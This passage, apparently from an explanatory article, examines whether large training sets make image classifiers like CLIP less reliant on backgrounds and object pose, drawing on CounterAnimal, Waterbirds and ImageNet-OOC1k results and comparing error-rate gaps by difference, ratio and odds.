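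Size and data together were not enough to predict how the networks ranked. The SWAG networks were trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, and some had more weights than the best EfficientNet, but none beat it. Abbas and Deny point out that Noisy Student training rotates and slants the pictures, while SWAG training only crops and flips them. CLIP also did worse than expected for a network trained on 400 million pictures, perhaps because it wasn't trained further on ImageNet's labels.

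The best networks still used the background. They became more accurate on rotated objects when the researchers removed the natural backgrounds. They also did better when the researchers rotated the whole picture than when they rotated only the object, apparently because an upright road behind an overturned bus, for example, made them less likely to choose the right label. The weaker networks did better with the background left upright. Broad training had reduced the number of errors, but the mismatch between object and background still caused some of them.

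A network that handles each kind of unusual change fairly well can still fail often on a photograph that combines several. When Abbas and Deny turned objects around all three axes and changed their size, even the best network was right only about 75% of the time. For most networks, multiplying the accuracy for each change gave a good estimate of the accuracy for both. If a network is right on 90% of resized objects and 80% of rotated ones, the estimate for objects that are both resized and rotated is 72%. A third independent change with 80% accuracy would reduce the estimate to about 58%.

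The losses were smaller on real objects. The researchers took about 10,000 images from videos people filmed while walking around everyday objects. Average accuracy was 5.2 points lower on these images than on ImageNetV2 photographs of the same ten kinds of object. Four networks with very large training sets, two of them CLIP models, did nearly as well on the video images as on the photographs. But these views were less extreme than the computer-generated ones, because someone walking around a chair films its back and sides but not its underside.

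### Polar bears on grass

Tests built around the mistakes of ImageNet classifiers may miss shortcuts that other models have learned. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) therefore built a test called CounterAnimal around the mistakes of a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, removed unclear ones, and recorded the background of each by hand. They then looked for animals on which the model's accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds.

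For each of the 45 remaining animals, the photographs with the easiest background formed the "easy" group and those with the hardest formed the "hard" group. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees.

Choosing the backgrounds by one model's scores exaggerates the gap for that model, since some of its highest and lowest scores will be due to chance. Its accuracy over all the animals was 30.2 points lower on the hard group. But accuracy also fell for every other CLIP model tested, by 9 to 24 points. These models differed in size and training data, so the shortcuts were not limited to one network.

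Wang and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers lost less accuracy from the change of group in CounterAnimal than CLIP models did. The result on ImageNet-A was the reverse, probably in part because ImageNet-A was built from the mistakes of ImageNet classifiers and CounterAnimal from those of CLIP models. Neither result proves that CLIP models rely more or less on backgrounds in general than ImageNet classifiers do.

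The paper argues that matching pictures to captions does not protect against such shortcuts. If most pictures with "polar bear" in the caption show snow, snow helps match the picture to the caption, just as it would help predict a label. This fits the finding by Fang and colleagues that CLIP's robustness comes from its training distribution. If bears and snow are correlated in the captioned pictures, collecting more pictures from the same source will preserve the correlation.

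CounterAnimal compares models of the same design trained on different image collections. For ViT-B/16, going from 400 million LAION pictures to 2 billion reduced the accuracy gap between common and unusual backgrounds only from 20.9 to 20.0 points. With 1 billion pictures from DataComp, a more carefully filtered collection, the gap was 16.1 points. For the larger ViT-L/14, the gaps were 17.6, 16.0 and 9.4 points, in the same order. Filtering and model size had more effect than adding pictures.

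### Whether the background is to blame

The easy and hard groups contain different photographs, so they may differ in more than background. Vultures against the sky are probably flying with their wings spread, while those in trees are perched. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal mainly to viewpoint, the animal's size in the picture and confusion between similar species. Its method finds the parts of each picture that most affected the model's answer and separates the animal from the background.

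*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports tests of OCCAM, a method that isolates the object before the model labels it. For two CLIP models trained on filtered data, the gaps of about 10 and 6 points hardly changed. Isolating the animal should have narrowed the gaps if the background had caused them, so reliance on backgrounds cannot be the only cause, although it may matter more in other models.

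Pasting the same animal onto different backgrounds avoids having to compare different photographs. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds, the artificial test with birds on land or water. CLIP recognised 88.3% of water birds shown on water and 70.1% of those shown on land. For land birds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. The background affected CLIP's answers even though it had been trained on 400 million pictures.

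The same paper's model, CLIPpy, was less sensitive to these backgrounds, although it was trained on only 12 million pictures. The smaller training set is unlikely to be the reason, and CLIPpy also differs from CLIP in design. The comparison therefore mainly shows that a large training set does not guarantee less reliance on the background.

Some evidence favours CLIP. *From What to How* (2025) searched inside CLIP models for features that contributed unusually often to confident answers and found more than 220 cases of possible failure. Some came from objects or scenes that often appear with a label, and others from words with two meanings, such as "crane", or from text in the picture. CLIP was better than simple classifiers with one final layer at telling the right object from misleading things that often appear with it, and larger CLIP models were better than smaller ones. It did much worse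 when a word had two meanings or the picture contained misleading text, problems that come with learning from captions.

### Fewer errors or a smaller gap

A model can make fewer errors in unusual settings simply because it makes fewer errors everywhere. Whether the setting affects it less depends on how one measures the gap between its error rates in usual and unusual settings. The table shows some of Wang and colleagues' CounterAnimal results, converted to error rates. The last column divides the error rate on hard backgrounds by the rate on easy ones.

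| CLIP model and training pictures | Errors, easy backgrounds | Errors, hard backgrounds | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, 2 billion from LAION | 26.8% | 46.8% | 20.0 points | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/14, 2 billion from LAION | 17.8% | 33.7% | 16.0 points | 1.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14, 2 billion from LAION | 12.4% | 23.0% | 10.6 points | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14, 1 billion from DataComp | 10.7% | 20.1% | 9.4 points | 1.9 |
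| ViT-L/14, 2 billion filtered by a network | 9.2% | 19.5% | 10.2 points | 2.1 |

From the first row to the third, the difference between the error rates on easy and hard backgrounds falls by almost half. But both error rates also fall by about half, so in every row an animal on a hard background is roughly twice as likely to get the wrong label as one on an easy background. Someone sorting 1,000 photographs of animals on hard backgrounds would still benefit greatly, because mistakes would drop from about 468 to 230.

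Another way to compare the groups is by the odds of a correct answer, which are 4 to 1 at 80% accuracy. In these five rows, the odds are 2.1 to 2.4 times as high on easy backgrounds as on hard ones. Larger models and filtered data seem to narrow this gap slightly in some cases, but by far less than the fall in the percentage-point gap suggests.

ImageNet-OOC1k varies the distance between object and background step by step, which allows the same kind of measurement for other networks. Bersch and colleagues calculated how the odds of a right answer change as the distance grows. Averaged over the 35 models, each additional 100 ranks of distance multiplied the odds by about 0.963, a reduction of about 32% over 1,000 ranks. The fitted reduction over 1,000 ranks ranged from about 24% for the model with the shallowest slope to 38% for the one with the steepest.

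CLIP's slope was also negative. The paper groups models by family and by whether they helped to define the distances, but does not compare slopes by training data. The models also differ in design and size, so a simple comparison could not isolate the effect of the data. The results rule out only the strong claim that training on hundreds of millions of varied pictures makes a model unaffected by the background.

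A fair test of whether broader data narrows the gap would involve training one network on several collections and showing each version the same objects in usual and unusual settings. CounterAnimal comes close to this in its training comparisons, but it uses different photographs for the two settings. ImageNet-OOC1k controls the pictures but not the training. Existing scores give much clearer evidence that the number of errors has fallen. A leading model today is far more likely to correctly label a banana in an odd place than one from 2019, even if it is still more reliable when the banana is in a fruit bowl.
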